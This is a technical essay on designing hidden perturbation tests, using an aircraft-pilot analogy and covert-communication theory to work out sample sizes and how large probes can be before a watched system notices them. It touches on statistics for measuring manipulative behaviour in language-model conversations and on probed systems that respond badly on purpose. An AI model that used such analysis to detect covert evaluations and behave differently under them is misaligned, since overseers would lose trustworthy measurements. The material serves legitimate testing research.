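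A tester may have two good reasons to give up this protection. A slow pilot may call for holding each push longer, and pushes that change abruptly from minute to minute might stand out in a slowly changing wind. In either case the tester should use the corrected count. The responses to successive pushes will also overlap, so the regression has to include the last few pushes as well as the current one.

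The correction can also reduce the number of pushes needed. Cliff and colleagues point out that when only one of the two series has a negative correlation from step to step, the data provide more information than the same number of independent observations. If the noise correlates at 0.9 and the pushes tend to alternate between left and right, with a correlation of −0.5, the same formula lowers the number needed from 275 to about 104. A slow crosswind affects a left push and the right push after it almost equally, so its effect largely cancels when the tester compares them. This requires a pilot who responds within the minute, and an alternating pattern may be easier to notice.

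Ignoring the problem can greatly increase the false-alarm rate. Cliff and colleagues applied standard tests, set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, to brain-imaging recordings. The actual rate was over 80% for one common measure of dependence and over 65% for another. A common remedy is to filter the series beforehand to remove their correlation over time, but this failed to control the rate in almost all of their simulations.

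Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, looked for the same fault in research on conversations with language models. Schessl compared 66 turn-level measures with labels for manipulative behaviour in 202 conversations containing 11,639 pairs of turns. Of the 81 associations that looked significant when every turn was treated as independent, 34 (42%) were no longer significant after correction. Schessl also found that 26 of about 30 recent papers computing statistics of this kind made no correction.

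The 42% may be somewhat too high. One of Schessl's two corrections uses only the measure's correlation from one turn to the next, rather than multiplying it by that of the labels. For running totals, which correlate at 0.93 between turns, this correction reduces 11,639 observations to 435. Under the product rule, the loss would be that large only if the labels hardly ever changed. If the labels also correlated at 0.93, about 870 observations would remain, and if they were independent between turns, all 11,639 would remain. The other correction resamples whole conversations and doesn't depend on this formula. In data that Schessl had set aside beforehand, 57% of the findings that passed the corrected tests replicated, compared with 30% of those that passed only the uncorrected test.

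In Schessl's comparison of measures, running totals and rolling averages drifted heavily, whereas a measure of how far each turn moved from the one before had a correlation of only 0.06 between successive values and an effective sample size of 89% of the nominal one. This is a reason to record the aircraft's change of heading in each minute rather than its heading.

A tester who doubts the correction can avoid it by using the random number generator that produced the pushes to produce a thousand other lists that are never applied. The tester then pairs each list with the responses from the real flight and computes the gain, which shows how large a gain arises by chance in the same wind. The lists have to come from the same generator. Haas and colleagues show that shuffling a drifting series destroys the drift, which makes the cut-off too low.

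### Systems that ignore small deviations

Many controllers do nothing until a deviation passes some threshold. An autopilot that ignores anything below 2 degrees would never respond to a push of 0.6 degrees in still air, so no number of such pushes would show that it makes corrections. In gusty air the same pushes can show this, because the autopilot responds to the total deviation. It ignores a gust of 1.7 degrees to the left, but an added push of 0.6 degrees to the left brings the total to 2.3 degrees and triggers a correction.

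Bussgang's theorem, which an engineer proved in 1952, gives the average effect. Demir and Björnson (2020), in *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems*, explain it as follows. Let x be a Gaussian input with average zero and U(x) the output of any fixed rule, however irregular. The output is then equal to B·x plus a distortion that has no correlation with x, where

B = E[U(x)·x] / E[x²] = E[U′(x)]

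E stands for the average and U′ for the slope of the rule. Burr, Elcock and Zhao (2024) add in *Bussgang revisited* that if the input is the sum of a Gaussian signal and independent Gaussian noise, the signal on its own passes through with the same factor B. Here the pushes are the signal and the gusts are the noise, so the average response to a push remains proportional to the push, and the tester can use the usual regression with a smaller gain. The distortion becomes part of the response noise.

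The average slope of the rule explains the earlier figure of about 80% for a controller that ignores deviations below 1σ and corrects larger ones in full. About 32% of deviations exceed the threshold, and in those minutes the controller also corrects the whole push. In rare cases, a push carries the total across the threshold and triggers a full correction that would not otherwise have happened. Each of these corrections is much larger than the push, so together they contribute another 48 percentage points.

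The autopilot's design matters a good deal. If it corrects only the excess over the threshold, crossing the threshold triggers no large correction, and only the 32% remains. The table shows both designs, with a gain of 0.5 beyond the threshold and a = 0.3σ.

| Threshold | Effective gain, whole deviation corrected | Pushes needed | Effective gain, only the excess corrected | Pushes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
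| None | 100% | 275 | 100% | 275 |
| 1σ | 80% | 428 | 32% | 2,729 |
| 2σ | 26% | 4,020 | 4.6% | about 133,000 |
| 3σ | 3% | about 320,000 | 0.3% | about 38 million |

At one push a minute, 38 million pushes would take more than 70 years. A threshold of 1σ makes the test somewhat harder if the autopilot corrects the whole deviation, but a threshold of 3σ makes it infeasible under either design.

The table assumes that each minute's deviation starts from zero, but uncorrected deviations in an aircraft's heading add up. With a threshold of 6 degrees (3σ), the spread of an uncorrected heading reaches the threshold after only nine minutes, so the autopilot will act fairly soon. It will act many minutes after the pushes that contributed to the deviation, so the tester has to look for the correction at those longer delays. The percentages are therefore most reliable for systems that deal with each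 disturbance separately.

They also depend on Gaussian noise. If the gusts could never exceed 1.5σ, no small push could carry the total past 2σ, and the effective gain would be zero instead of 26%. Burr and colleagues show how much noise it takes to smooth out a stepped rule. They passed a signal through a device that rounds its input to one of eight levels. The average output followed the signal almost linearly between the top and bottom levels when the noise was at least half a step, but not when it was a tenth of a step.

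Bussgang's theorem also covers controllers that don't scale their corrections to the error. Suppose an autopilot always turns the nose by exactly 1 degree, to the right if it is left of north and to the left if it is right of north. Demir and Björnson's formula for this kind of rule gives an effective gain of √(2/π)·(1/σ), or 0.4 when σ is 2 degrees. The tester could detect this autopilot about as easily as one that scales its corrections smoothly, because every push slightly changes the chance that the nose is left of north.

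### Choosing the direction of the push

A push helps only to the extent that it moves something the pilot controls. Suppose the tester spreads the same total variance equally over heading and pitch (the angle of the nose above the horizon), with each measured in units of its natural noise. If the pilot corrects only the heading, half of the variance has no use, and the number of pushes needed doubles from 275 to 550. If the variance is spread equally over ten variables and the pilot still corrects only one, the number rises to about 2,750. Direction can also matter within a single variable. A pilot with restricted airspace to the east may correct only deviations to the right, which halves the average gain and quadruples the number to about 1,100. If the tester suspects this and analyses only the minutes in which the nose was already to the right, a total of about 550 pushes is enough.

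Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, simulated a case in which the choice of probe decided whether the test worked at all. They call a radar cognitive if it allocates its resources to maximise some utility, meaning a consistent measure of how good a result is. The simulated radar divides its time among the tester's three targets. The tester makes each target harder or easier to track by changing how erratically the target manoeuvres, and then observes how the radar changes its allocation.

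The test comes from economics. If a shopper buys apples when pears cost less, and later buys pears when apples cost less, no fixed preference can explain both choices. Afriat's theorem turns this idea into a set of inequalities that the choices satisfy if and only if some utility function could have produced them. Because the tester measures the radar's allocation with some error, even a perfect maximiser will appear to violate the inequalities slightly. The test therefore allows violations as large as the measurement noise could cause, so with enough noise almost any set of choices passes.

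Krishnamurthy and colleagues' names for the errors are the reverse of those in the aircraft example. Their null hypothesis, which stands unless the data contradict it, is that the radar is cognitive. A Type I error is therefore rejecting a cognitive radar, which the test limits to a probability of at most 5%, and a Type II error is calling a radar cognitive when it is not. For the aircraft, the null hypothesis is an empty cockpit, so the equivalent of their Type II error, reporting a pilot who isn't there, is a Type I error, or false alarm.

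With 20 rounds of random probes and a measurement error of 0.1, the test had a Type II error rate of 1, meaning that it classified every radar whose preferences changed at random from round to round as cognitive. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then used an algorithm to improve the probes. At each step it shifted all 60 numbers that describe the probes (three targets in 20 rounds) slightly up or down at random, estimated the error rate for this shift and for the opposite one, and moved towards the better of the two. After 200 steps the Type II error rate was below 0.2, with the same measurement error and number of rounds.

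A tester should not expect the same improvement with hidden pushes. The search required only that the probes not be negative, so they could be any size, and the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from direction alone. The simulated radar also did not deliberately respond badly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mention that a radar aware of the probing might do so, but they leave that case aside. Finally, the algorithm could try its probes on thousands of simulated radars before choosing a design. A tester without a good simulation of the pilot would have to find the best direction with real pushes, then confirm any correction with new ones.

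Estimating what the pilot believes may take far more data than detecting whether the pilot corrects. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) describes a case in which one system estimates another's estimates and the two feed into each other. The variance of the result then falls only as n^(−1/3), compared with 1/n for the gain, so halving the standard error takes 64 times as much data instead of four times.

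## How large a perturbation can be before the system can tell

The sample sizes so far are for a pilot who never looks for signs of a test. A suspicious pilot could record the heading and their own corrections, and use them to work out how far each minute's disturbance turned the nose. To be safe, the tester should assume this pilot knows the natural noise exactly and everything about the tester's method except the random numbers.

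### The excess-variance test

The pushes average zero and are independent of the gusts, so they don't change the average disturbance. They only raise its variance, from σ² to σ²(1 + ε). The pilot's best way to detect them is therefore to square each minute's disturbance, add up the squares, and suspect a test if the sum is too large.

Over n minutes, the natural noise gives a sum of about nσ², with a standard deviation of σ²√(2n) across flights. The pushes add nεσ² on average. In an hour, pushes of 0.4 degrees (ε = 0.04) add 2.4σ², while the standard deviation is about 11σ², so the pilot's test beats guessing by only about 0.09. In 100 hours, they add 240σ², the standard deviation is about 110σ², and the margin rises to about 0.73.

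Relative entropy turns this into a general limit. For one disturbance x, take the logarithm of how much more probable x is with pushes than without them:

ln(ratio) = −½·ln(1 + ε) + (x²/2σ²)·ε/(1 + ε)

The relative entropy D is the average of this quantity when the pushes are present. In that case x² averages σ²(1 + ε), so

D = ½(ε − ln(1 + ε)) ≈ ε²/4

Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, use the same formula for a hidden radio transmitter and show that the relative entropy is at most ε²/4. Relative entropy adds over independent minutes, so the total for n minutes is at most nε²/4.

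Pinsker's inequality converts relative entropy into error rates. In the form that Lo and Bloch use, no test can bring the sum of its false-alarm and miss probabilities below 1 − √(D/2), where D is now the total over all n minutes. The pilot's margin over guessing is therefore at most ε√(n/8). Keeping it within the concealment limit η requires

ε ≤ η√(8/n)

The table applies this rule with η = 0.1, which would allow the pilot, for example, 45% false alarms and 45% misses.

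| Minutes with pushes | Largest ε | Largest a | Total variance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.34 degrees | 2.8σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.0089 | 0.19 degrees | 8.9σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.0028 | 0.11 degrees | 28σ² |

Under the square-root law, the total variance a test can hide grows with the square root of its length n, so a test a hundred times as long can hide only ten times as much. Chang and Bloch (2023) prove in *Covert Online Decision Making* that when a prober must stay hidden while identifying an unknown property of a system, the probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially with √n. If the prober didn't need to hide, it would fall exponentially with n.

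The rule sets the limit on ε slightly lower than necessary. When η = 0.1 and ε is at that limit, the excess-variance test beats guessing by only about 0.08, so the tester could raise ε by about a quarter. Chang and Bloch use a looser version of Pinsker's inequality, which would give ε ≤ 2η/√n, about 30% below the limit in the table.

The count n includes every minute of pushes that the same pilot experiences, across all flights. If the pilot keeps records, ten one-hour tests are as detectable as one ten-hour test. Watching for longer after the pushes stop doesn't help the pilot detect them, because Chang and Bloch's bound already allows for it.

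### Pushes in one direction

A tester who always pushes to the left shifts the average disturbance, which is much easier to detect than a change in its spread. The relative entropy per minute is then ε/2 instead of ε²/4. For pushes of 0.4 degrees, this is 0.02 instead of 0.0004, fifty times as much.

After an hour of such pushes, the pilot's best test beats guessing by 0.56, compared with 0.09 for pushes in random directions. Even a pilot who doesn't know whether to expect pushes to the left or to the right can beat guessing by about 0.41. Pinsker's inequality now gives nε ≤ 4η². With η = 0.1, the total hidden variance can't exceed 0.04σ² however long the test lasts, and a single push of 0.4 degrees reaches that limit.

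The same applies to any pattern the pilot can predict. If the list of random numbers leaks, the pilot can compare the disturbances with it, just as the tester compares the responses with it, and the margin after an hour is again 0.56. Reusing one list of 60 pushes every hour is also risky, because if the pilot averages the disturbances at each minute of the hour over many hours, the gusts cancel out, revealing the list.

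### Noise-sized and noise-like

Even small perturbations can differ greatly from natural noise in their distribution, in how they change over time, and in when they arrive.

The shape of the noise distribution can matter more than the size of the noise. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) shows that hidden communication is impossible in uniform noise, where all values within certain limits are equally likely and no others occur. Uniform gusts with a standard deviation of 2 degrees never turn the nose by more than 3.46 degrees in a minute. If the tester adds 0.4 degrees to the left or right, the total exceeds 3.46 degrees about once every 17 minutes. The first time this happens, the pilot knows that the wind alone did not cause the turn.

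Bouette and colleagues also derive the total distribution that gives a hidden sender the most room. It is the noise's probability density, raised to a power slightly below 1 and rescaled. For Gaussian noise, this is a slightly wider Gaussian, which the tester can produce by adding Gaussian pushes. For uniform noise, it is the same uniform distribution, which leaves no room for a push.

Gusts with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and more extreme values than a Gaussian, require a different kind of push. The tester should make the sum of gust and push follow a slightly wider Laplace distribution. For 4% more variance, this means doing nothing in about 96% of minutes and, in the rest, adding a push about the size of a gust, also drawn from a Laplace distribution. Small Gaussian pushes every minute add the same variance but round off the sharp peak. By direct calculation,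 they give the pilot about eleven times as much relative entropy per minute. The tester therefore needs to know the shape of the natural noise before choosing how to push.

The pushes also need the same spectrum as the wind, meaning the same mix of slow and fast variation. In a wind whose gusts correlate at 0.9 from one minute to the next, a disturbance to the left usually continues. If each push is independent of the previous one, the nose jumps one minute and the jump is gone the next. For pushes with ε = 0.04, this raises the relative entropy per minute from 0.0004 to about 0.039, a factor of about 100, which would give the pilot good reason to suspect a test within an hour.

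If the pushes also correlate at 0.9, the relative entropy falls back to 0.0004. But with the plain regression, the tester then needs about ten times as many pushes, as the previous section showed. The tester has to give up some statistical power or some concealment, depending on how closely the pilot is likely to look.

The timing of a push can also reveal the test. Suppose the tab turns the nose within the first second of each minute, while gusts arrive at any time. In that second the gusts contribute only about a sixtieth of the variance they contribute over the whole minute, so a push with ε = 0.04 over the minute has ε = 2.4 over the second. A pilot who checks that second would notice the push within minutes. The tester can avoid this by turning the nose gradually over the whole minute.

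### Small pushes every minute or larger ones now and then

A tester who wants to add 4% to the average variance could push with ε = 0.04 every minute, or with ε = 0.8 in one minute out of 20. The larger pushes are a poor choice if the pilot knows when they come. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that using equal power in every time slot hides the most total power for a given total relative entropy. A known schedule of one large push every 20 minutes would produce about 14 times as much relative entropy as small pushes every minute.

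If the tester picks the minutes at random, the difference is much smaller. Lo and Bloch model probing as a random choice each time between acting and not acting, and measure how much a single probe changes the watcher's readings with a quantity called the chi-square distance, χ². For very rare pushes, each with probability q, the relative entropy per minute is about ½q²χ². When the sizes of the pushes are Gaussian, with power ratio ε in the minutes when they occur,

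χ² = 1/√(1 − ε²) − 1

The table compares this with constant pushes of the same average variance. The last column is for pushes of equal size, each sent left or right by a coin flip, for which χ² = cosh(ε) − 1.

| ε of each rare push | Relative entropy, Gaussian sizes | Relative entropy, fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.03 times | 1.00 times |
| 0.5 | 1.24 times | 1.02 times |
| 0.8 | 2.08 times | 1.05 times |
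| 0.95 | 4.9 times | 1.08 times |

Rare Gaussian pushes with ε = 0.8 therefore lose about twice as much concealment as constant ones. At one push every 20 minutes, which isn't very rare, a direct calculation gives a factor of about 1.4. Most of the extra loss comes from the few Gaussian pushes that are much larger than average, so a fixed size of about 1.8 degrees is much better. For small constant pushes, the difference between Gaussian and fixed sizes is less than 0.1%.

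In Gaussian noise, rare pushes are never harder to detect than constant pushes with the same variance. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that among all signals with a given variance, whether steady or intermittent, the least detectable are those that keep the total Gaussian and independent over time. Larger pushes are useful because they draw a stronger response. For an autopilot that corrects only the excess over 2σ, pushes of 1.8 degrees raise the effective gain from 4.6% of its full value to 7.5%. The tester then needs only about 37% as much total push variance, which far outweighs a 5% increase in relative entropy.

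Larger pushes don't help if the system corrects only disturbances above a threshold that natural noise never reaches. Any push that triggers a correction must then produce a disturbance that the wind alone could not, so the system could detect the push. No hidden perturbation can test such a system unless uncorrected deviations add up from one minute to the next.

### Noise the system can predict

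The rule also assumes that the pilot can't tell in advance what the gusts will do. Ahmadi and colleagues study a watcher with every advantage that a real one could have. It knows the timing, the calibration of its instruments and the public part of the signal. It subtracts its best estimate of everything it can predict, and looks for the hidden signal in what remains. The relevant noise variance is that of the remainder:

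σ₀² = σ_W² + σ_e²

Here σ_W² is the variance of the noise in the watcher's receiver, and σ_e² is the variance of the watcher's prediction error. The largest hidden power is 2σ₀²√(δ/n), where δ is the total relative entropy that the transmitter allows. Setting δ = 2η² gives the concealment rule again, with σ₀ in place of σ.

For the aircraft, σ₀ is the spread of the disturbances after the pilot subtracts whatever a wind gauge, a weather forecast or the previous minute's gusts can predict. If a gauge accounts for 75% of the variance, σ₀ falls from 2 degrees to 1. Pushes of 0.4 degrees then have a power ratio of 0.16 instead of 0.04, and the relative entropy per minute rises about fifteenfold. The tester has to halve the pushes to keep them hidden. If the gauge accounts for 99% of the variance, the tester has to cut them to a tenth of their original size.

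The tester often can't know how well the pilot predicts. Ahmadi and colleagues propose a conservative design for this case. It counts only the receiver noise and assumes that the watcher predicts everything else perfectly. In one of their examples, with σ_W² = σ_e² = 2, this halves how much the transmitter can send. The loss would be far greater for an aircraft, because a pilot's compass may be much steadier than the wind. The conservative design would then allow only pushes too small to be useful. A tester who wants useful pushes must assume something about what the pilot can't foresee, and should state that assumption with the result.

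These results also require the remaining noise to be Gaussian with a variance that the watcher knows. That variance may change over time, as when the afternoon is forecast to be gustier than the morning. Ahmadi and colleagues find that the transmitter should make its power proportional to σ₀⁴, so that noise with twice the spread allows a signal with four times the spread. But their receiver has constant noise, whereas gusty air also adds to the tester's response noise. If the response noise is proportional to the gusts, the same calculation gives a power proportional to σ₀². The tester should then double the size of the pushes when the gusts double and give the calmer minutes more weight in the regression.

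### When the system does not know the noise level

A pilot who knows only that the gusts have a spread of about 2 degrees may never detect an extra 1% of variance, because a slightly stronger wind would look the same. The pilot could eventually detect it if they knew the spread was exactly 2 degrees.

*SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) describes this limit for radio receivers. When the noise level is even slightly uncertain, there is a signal-to-noise ratio, the "SNR wall", below which a detector can't work reliably no matter how long it observes. Suppose the variance of the gusts could be anything from σ²/1.1 to 1.1σ², a spread between about 1.91 and 2.10 degrees. By the usual formula, the wall would be at ε = 1.1 − 1/1.1 = 0.19, or pushes of about 0.87 degrees, which is far more than the concealment rule allows in a long test.

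*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the SNR wall is the wrong guarantee for someone who wants to hide a signal. Below the wall, a detector fails at the worst-case noise level. A tester needs the system to miss the perturbation in general, and a system that only has to be right at most noise levels can still perform very well when the perturbation is below the wall.

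He and colleagues instead average over the possible noise levels. They assume that the watcher has unlimited time, so it knows the total variance exactly and is unsure only how much of it is natural. If the logarithm of the natural variance is equally likely to lie anywhere between −ln ρ and +ln ρ from its usual value, the largest safe power ratio is

ε = ρ^(2η−1) − 1/ρ

With ρ = 1.1 and η = 0.1, this gives a safe level of 0.0175, about a tenth of the wall. At ε = 0.19, just below the wall, the pilot's best test would beat guessing by more than 0.99. The safe level falls to zero as η does, so uncertainty about the wind never hides a push completely.

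Even so, a limit of 0.0175 that holds indefinitely is useful in long tests, because the ordinary rule with η = 0.1 drops below that level after about 260 minutes. Beyond that point, the pilot's uncertainty can hide a larger perturbation than the rule allows, and the total hidden variance can grow in proportion to n instead of √n.

The uncertainty helps the hidden party only if it concerns a level that stays the same throughout the test. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter*, note that an unobserved quantity that varies independently each time doesn't help. It becomes part of the noise statistics, which the watcher can learn.

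A tester can also lose this cover by starting the pushes in the middle of a flight, because the pilot can then compare the spread before and after without knowing the natural level. If the two periods are equally long, the pilot needs only twice as many minutes of pushes as one who knows σ exactly. The pushes should therefore begin before the pilot can measure the wind, or when the weather is changing anyway. A pilot with hundreds of hours in the same conditions probably knows σ well enough for the ordinary rule to apply.

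Not knowing when to look also handicaps the pilot slightly. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work on a transmitter that secretly picks one of T time slots of length n. The amount it can hide grows roughly as √(n·log T), which rises very slowly with T. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) suggests, from numerical results, that when the noise level is uncertain there may be a best number of observations for the hidden party, so a longer transmission isn't always better.

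### Replacing noise instead of adding it

All these limits arise because the pushes are added to the natural noise. ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026) explain in *From Classical to Quantum Channels* that the square-root law holds when a sender can't transmit without changing the distribution of what the watcher sees, as with ordinary Gaussian noise. They list several ways around the law, including a helper that produces noise and a sender that knows part of the noise in advance.

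The simplest way to hide the pushes on the aircraft is to replace an existing source of noise. Suppose a worn motor has always made the tail tab twitch at random, turning the nose by about 0.4 degrees each minute. If the tester repairs the motor and drives the tab with random numbers from the same distribution, the pilot sees the same statistics. The relative entropy is zero, so the test can continue for as long as the tester likes. The tester still needs about 618 pushes to detect a gain of 0.5, because replacing the noise doesn't make the pilot's corrections any larger.

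A tester who can observe only some of the noise can use a method that Lee and colleagues describe for radio, in which the sender cancels a fraction of the noise it knows about and replaces it with its own signal. Suppose a sensor ahead of the aircraft lets the tester foresee the part of the gusts that makes up 20% of their variance. If the tester uses the tab to cancel a tenth of each foreseen gust, that part's standard deviation falls to 90% of its original value and its variance to 81%. This removes 19% of 20%, or 3.8%, of the total variance. The tester can replace it with random pushes of about 0.39 degrees, which leaves the distribution of the total disturbance unchanged.

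Lee and colleagues prove that with such knowledge the hidden sender can transmit at a steady rate through Gaussian noise, instead of being limited by the square-root law. *Keyless Covert Communication via Channel State Information* (2020) gives further examples in which the rate is positive only with this knowledge, and shows that the sender and receiver can draw their shared secret from the noise itself. A tester doesn't need a shared secret, because the same person sends the pushes and analyses the responses.

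If a system has coarse sensors, the tester may be able to hide pushes from it completely without any such preparation. ZivariFard and colleagues analyse a watcher whose readings can take only two values. Suppose an autopilot's sensor reports only whether each minute's disturbance was to the left or to the right. Without pushes, each reading occurs half the time, and adding random pushes to both sides doesn't change that. If nothing carries over from one minute to the next, the readings don't reveal the pushes, however large they are. The tester can still detect the autopilot, as with the one that always turns the nose by exactly 1 degree.

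Replacing noise works only if the replacement matches the original in every respect the pilot can observe, including its spectrum and timing. In the sensor example, a pilot with a gauge for the foreseen gusts would notice that they now turn the nose only 90% as far as they used to. Similarly, in the worn motor example, a pilot who can feel the tab twitch may stop treating the twitches as wind. The safest noise source is one the tester has controlled since before the pilot's first flight, because the pilot has no earlier record to compare it with.

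## Where hiding makes the test useless

To be both reliable and hidden, a test must keep the total variance of its pushes between a minimum set by the sample-size formula and a maximum set by the concealment rule. In a short test, the minimum is above the maximum, so no size of push works. The maximum grows with the length of the test and eventually reaches the minimum, but this can take years if the correction is weak.

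### Combining the two rules

Let V be the total variance that the pushes must add, in units of σ². The sample-size formula gives

V = nε = (z_α + z_β)²·r² / (g²·σ²)

For a gain of 0.5, with r = σ, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, V is about 24.7. The concealment rule, ε ≤ η√(8/n), allows a total of at most η√(8n). Setting this equal to V and solving for n gives

n = V² / (8η²) = (z_α + z_β)⁴·r⁴ / (8·η²·g⁴·σ⁴)

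With η = 0.1, the tester needs 7,645 minutes, or 127 hours, of flying with pushes of 0.057σ (about 0.11 degrees). If the tester didn't need to hide the pushes, 2-degree pushes would give the same power in 25 minutes.

The formula squares V, so anything that multiplies the number of pushes in an open test by some factor multiplies the length of a hidden test by that factor squared. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the 7,645-minute example.

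| Change | Factor in an open test | Factor in a hidden test | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response noise halved | 0.25 | 0.06 | 478 |
| Power of 90% instead of 80% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 14,700 |
| Known passive return of 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18,700 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 5% | 2.5 | 6.3 | 47,800 |
| Gain of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 122,000 |
| Autopilot that corrects only the excess over 1σ | 9.9 | 99 | 754,000 |

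The test in the last row would take nearly a year and a half of continuous flying. The tester can do the most about the first row. For the pilot with a gain of 0.5, recording the rudder instead of the change of heading shortens a hidden test from about 13,600 minutes (more than nine days) to 849 minutes (14 hours).

Loosening the concealment limit also shortens the test. Since n is proportional to 1/η², doubling η to 0.2 cuts the test to a quarter of its length. The concealment rule also allows ε to be about a quarter larger than the value used here, which would shorten every hidden test by 36% and reduce the 7,645 minutes to about 4,900. The figures below leave that slack unused as a margin for mistakes about the wind.

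### Why smaller pushes are better hidden

Longer tests with smaller pushes favour the tester because only the tester knows the pushes. Each response shifts by g times a known push, so the relative entropy between the responses with and without a pilot averages g²ε/2 per minute when r = σ. The pilot sees only extra variance, for which the relative entropy is about ε²/4 per minute.

If the tester makes each push a tenth as large, each push gives the tester 1/100 as much evidence and the pilot 1/10,000 as much. The tester can make up the loss with 100 times as many pushes, and the pilot still ends up with only 1/100 as much evidence as before.

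The next table compares three tests that all have 80% power against a gain of 0.5. Each adds the same total variance, about 24.7σ², but the pilot has to notice it against chance variation in the sum of squared disturbances, and that variation grows with √n.

| Size of pushes | Minutes | Flying time | Chance variation in the sum | Pilot's advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3σ | 275 | 4.6 hours | 23σ² | 39% |
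| 0.1σ | 2,473 | 41 hours | 70σ² | 14% |
| 0.057σ | 7,645 | 127 hours | 124σ² | 8% |

The first test is poorly suited to hiding. If the pilot sets the threshold so that the two kinds of error are equally likely, each occurs about 31% of the time.

The tester's advantage disappears if the list of pushes is lost. The tester would then have to look for extra variance in the responses, as the pilot does in the disturbances, but with a signal weakened by the factor g. Under the concealment rule, the tester could never beat guessing by more than ηg², however long the test lasts. For a gain of 0.5, this limit is 0.025.

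*Covertness as a resource constraint in quantum target sensing* compares two light probes that look identical to the adversary but differ in what is known about the signals. For one probe, the sender keeps an entangled partner of each signal as a reference, while for the other, the receiver knows only the distribution from which the sender drew the random signals. With the reference, information about the target grows in proportion to the number of signals, but without it, the information stays at a level set by the permitted risk of detection, however many signals the sender uses. The growth is proportional to the number of signals rather than to its square root because the probe replaces background light of about the same brightness, which is much like replacing the noise of a worn tab motor.

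### The smallest gain a hidden test can find

Solving the combined formula for the gain gives

g = (z_α + z_β)·(r/σ) / (8η²n)^(1/4)

Because the smallest detectable gain shrinks as the fourth root of the test's length, halving it takes 16 times as long, compared with four times as long in an open test with pushes of a fixed size. The table uses η = 0.1 and r = σ. Its last two columns are for a pilot who can predict part of the wind.

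| Minutes with pushes | Flying time | Smallest gain, no prediction | Smallest gain, 75% of variance predicted | Smallest gain, 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 hours | none | none | none |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 0.83 | none | none |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 0.47 | 0.93 | none |
| 100,000 | 69 days | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

"None" means that the formula gives a gain above 1, so the test misses, more than 20% of the time, even a pilot who cancels every deviation in full. Without prediction, the gain exceeds 1 below about 478 minutes. If the tester records only the change of heading and doesn't adjust for the heading before each push, r² is 2σ² for a perfect pilot and the limit rises to about 1,900 minutes.

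A hidden test of 300 minutes has only about 30% power to detect a pilot who corrects with a gain of 0.5. Finding no correction is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely in an empty cockpit as with that pilot.

### A system that predicts the noise

If the pilot can predict part of each gust, σ₀, the spread of the unpredictable remainder, takes the place of σ in the combined formula:

n = (z_α + z_β)⁴·r⁴ / (8·η²·g⁴·σ₀⁴)

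If a pilot predicts 90% of the variance, σ₀² is a tenth of σ², so n rises a hundredfold. Testing for a gain of 0.5 then takes about 765,000 minutes, or 17 months, and even testing for full correction takes 33 days.

The hundredfold increase assumes that the pilot knows something about the wind that the tester doesn't. A tester with the same wind gauge can add its readings to the regression and remove the predictable gusts, along with the pilot's reactions to them, from the response noise. If r² also falls to a tenth, the test for a gain of 0.5 takes 7,645 minutes again. The ratio r/σ₀ therefore matters more than the strength of the wind. The better of two days for a test is the one whose gusts the pilot can't foresee but the tester can measure afterwards.

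The tester also needs to know roughly how well the pilot can predict. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) states the square-root law for a hidden sender who knows a lower bound on the adversary's noise. Without such a bound on σ₀, the tester can't say that any size of push is safe, and no column of the table above applies.

Two exceptions from the previous section change these figures considerably. If pushes of 0.4 degrees replace existing noise, the test for a gain of 0.5 again takes 618 minutes. It would take about 1,400 minutes if the natural variance remained uncertain by 10%.

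### The square-root law for sensing

The same trade-off appears in the published theory of covert sensing. *Fundamental limits of quantum-secure covert optical sensing* considers a sensor that measures how far an object shifts the phase of light, meaning the position of its waves in their cycle. The adversary collects all the light that doesn't return to the sensor and can make any measurement that quantum mechanics permits. The mean squared error of the estimate falls as 1/n in ordinary sensing, but only as 1/√n if the sensor must stay hidden. If the error falls faster than that in the long run, the adversary detects the sensor with high probability.

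The aircraft model gives the same rate. If the pushes are as large as the concealment rule allows, the variance of the estimated gain is

variance of ĝ = r² / (σ²·η·√(8n))

With η = 0.1 and r = σ, a hundredfold increase in data, from 10,000 minutes to a million, reduces the standard error only from 0.19 to 0.06.

Better equipment doesn't change this rate. Ordinary laser light and a standard receiver already achieve 1/√n, with a mean squared error at most twice the lowest that any receiver could get from the same light. In the long run, the entangled probe that the paper analyses can at best halve the error of the ordinary setup. Once the sensor is close to these limits, the only way to improve much is to use more modes, which are independent slots for a light signal. Each mode corresponds to one minute in the aircraft example.

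*Covert Signaling for Communication and Sensing over the Bosonic Channels* (Tan, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the square-root law for detection as well as estimation. When the sensor only has to decide whether a target is present, the probability of error falls exponentially with √n, the same rate that Chang and Bloch found. Tahmasbi and Bloch prove a closely related result for choosing among a finite list of possibilities. Their problem is the nearest published equivalent of deciding between "correction" and "no correction". The exponent in their result grows as √(nδ), where δ is the total relative entropy that the adversary may receive. For the aircraft, δ is 2η², so the exponent grows as η√n, as does the total hidden variance.

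Tahmasbi and Bloch also describe an ideal case in which the square-root law does not apply. If the prober uses entangled probes and recovers every signal without loss or noise, it can identify the right possibility without error. The relative entropy at the adversary then falls as 1/n, so a longer test is better hidden and still perfectly accurate. The aircraft formula behaves similarly as r approaches zero, because a tester with a perfect record of noiseless responses could recognise a correction to a single tiny push. The square-root law is a problem only because the tester's own measurements are noisy, which is another reason to pay for accurate rudder recordings before flying for months.

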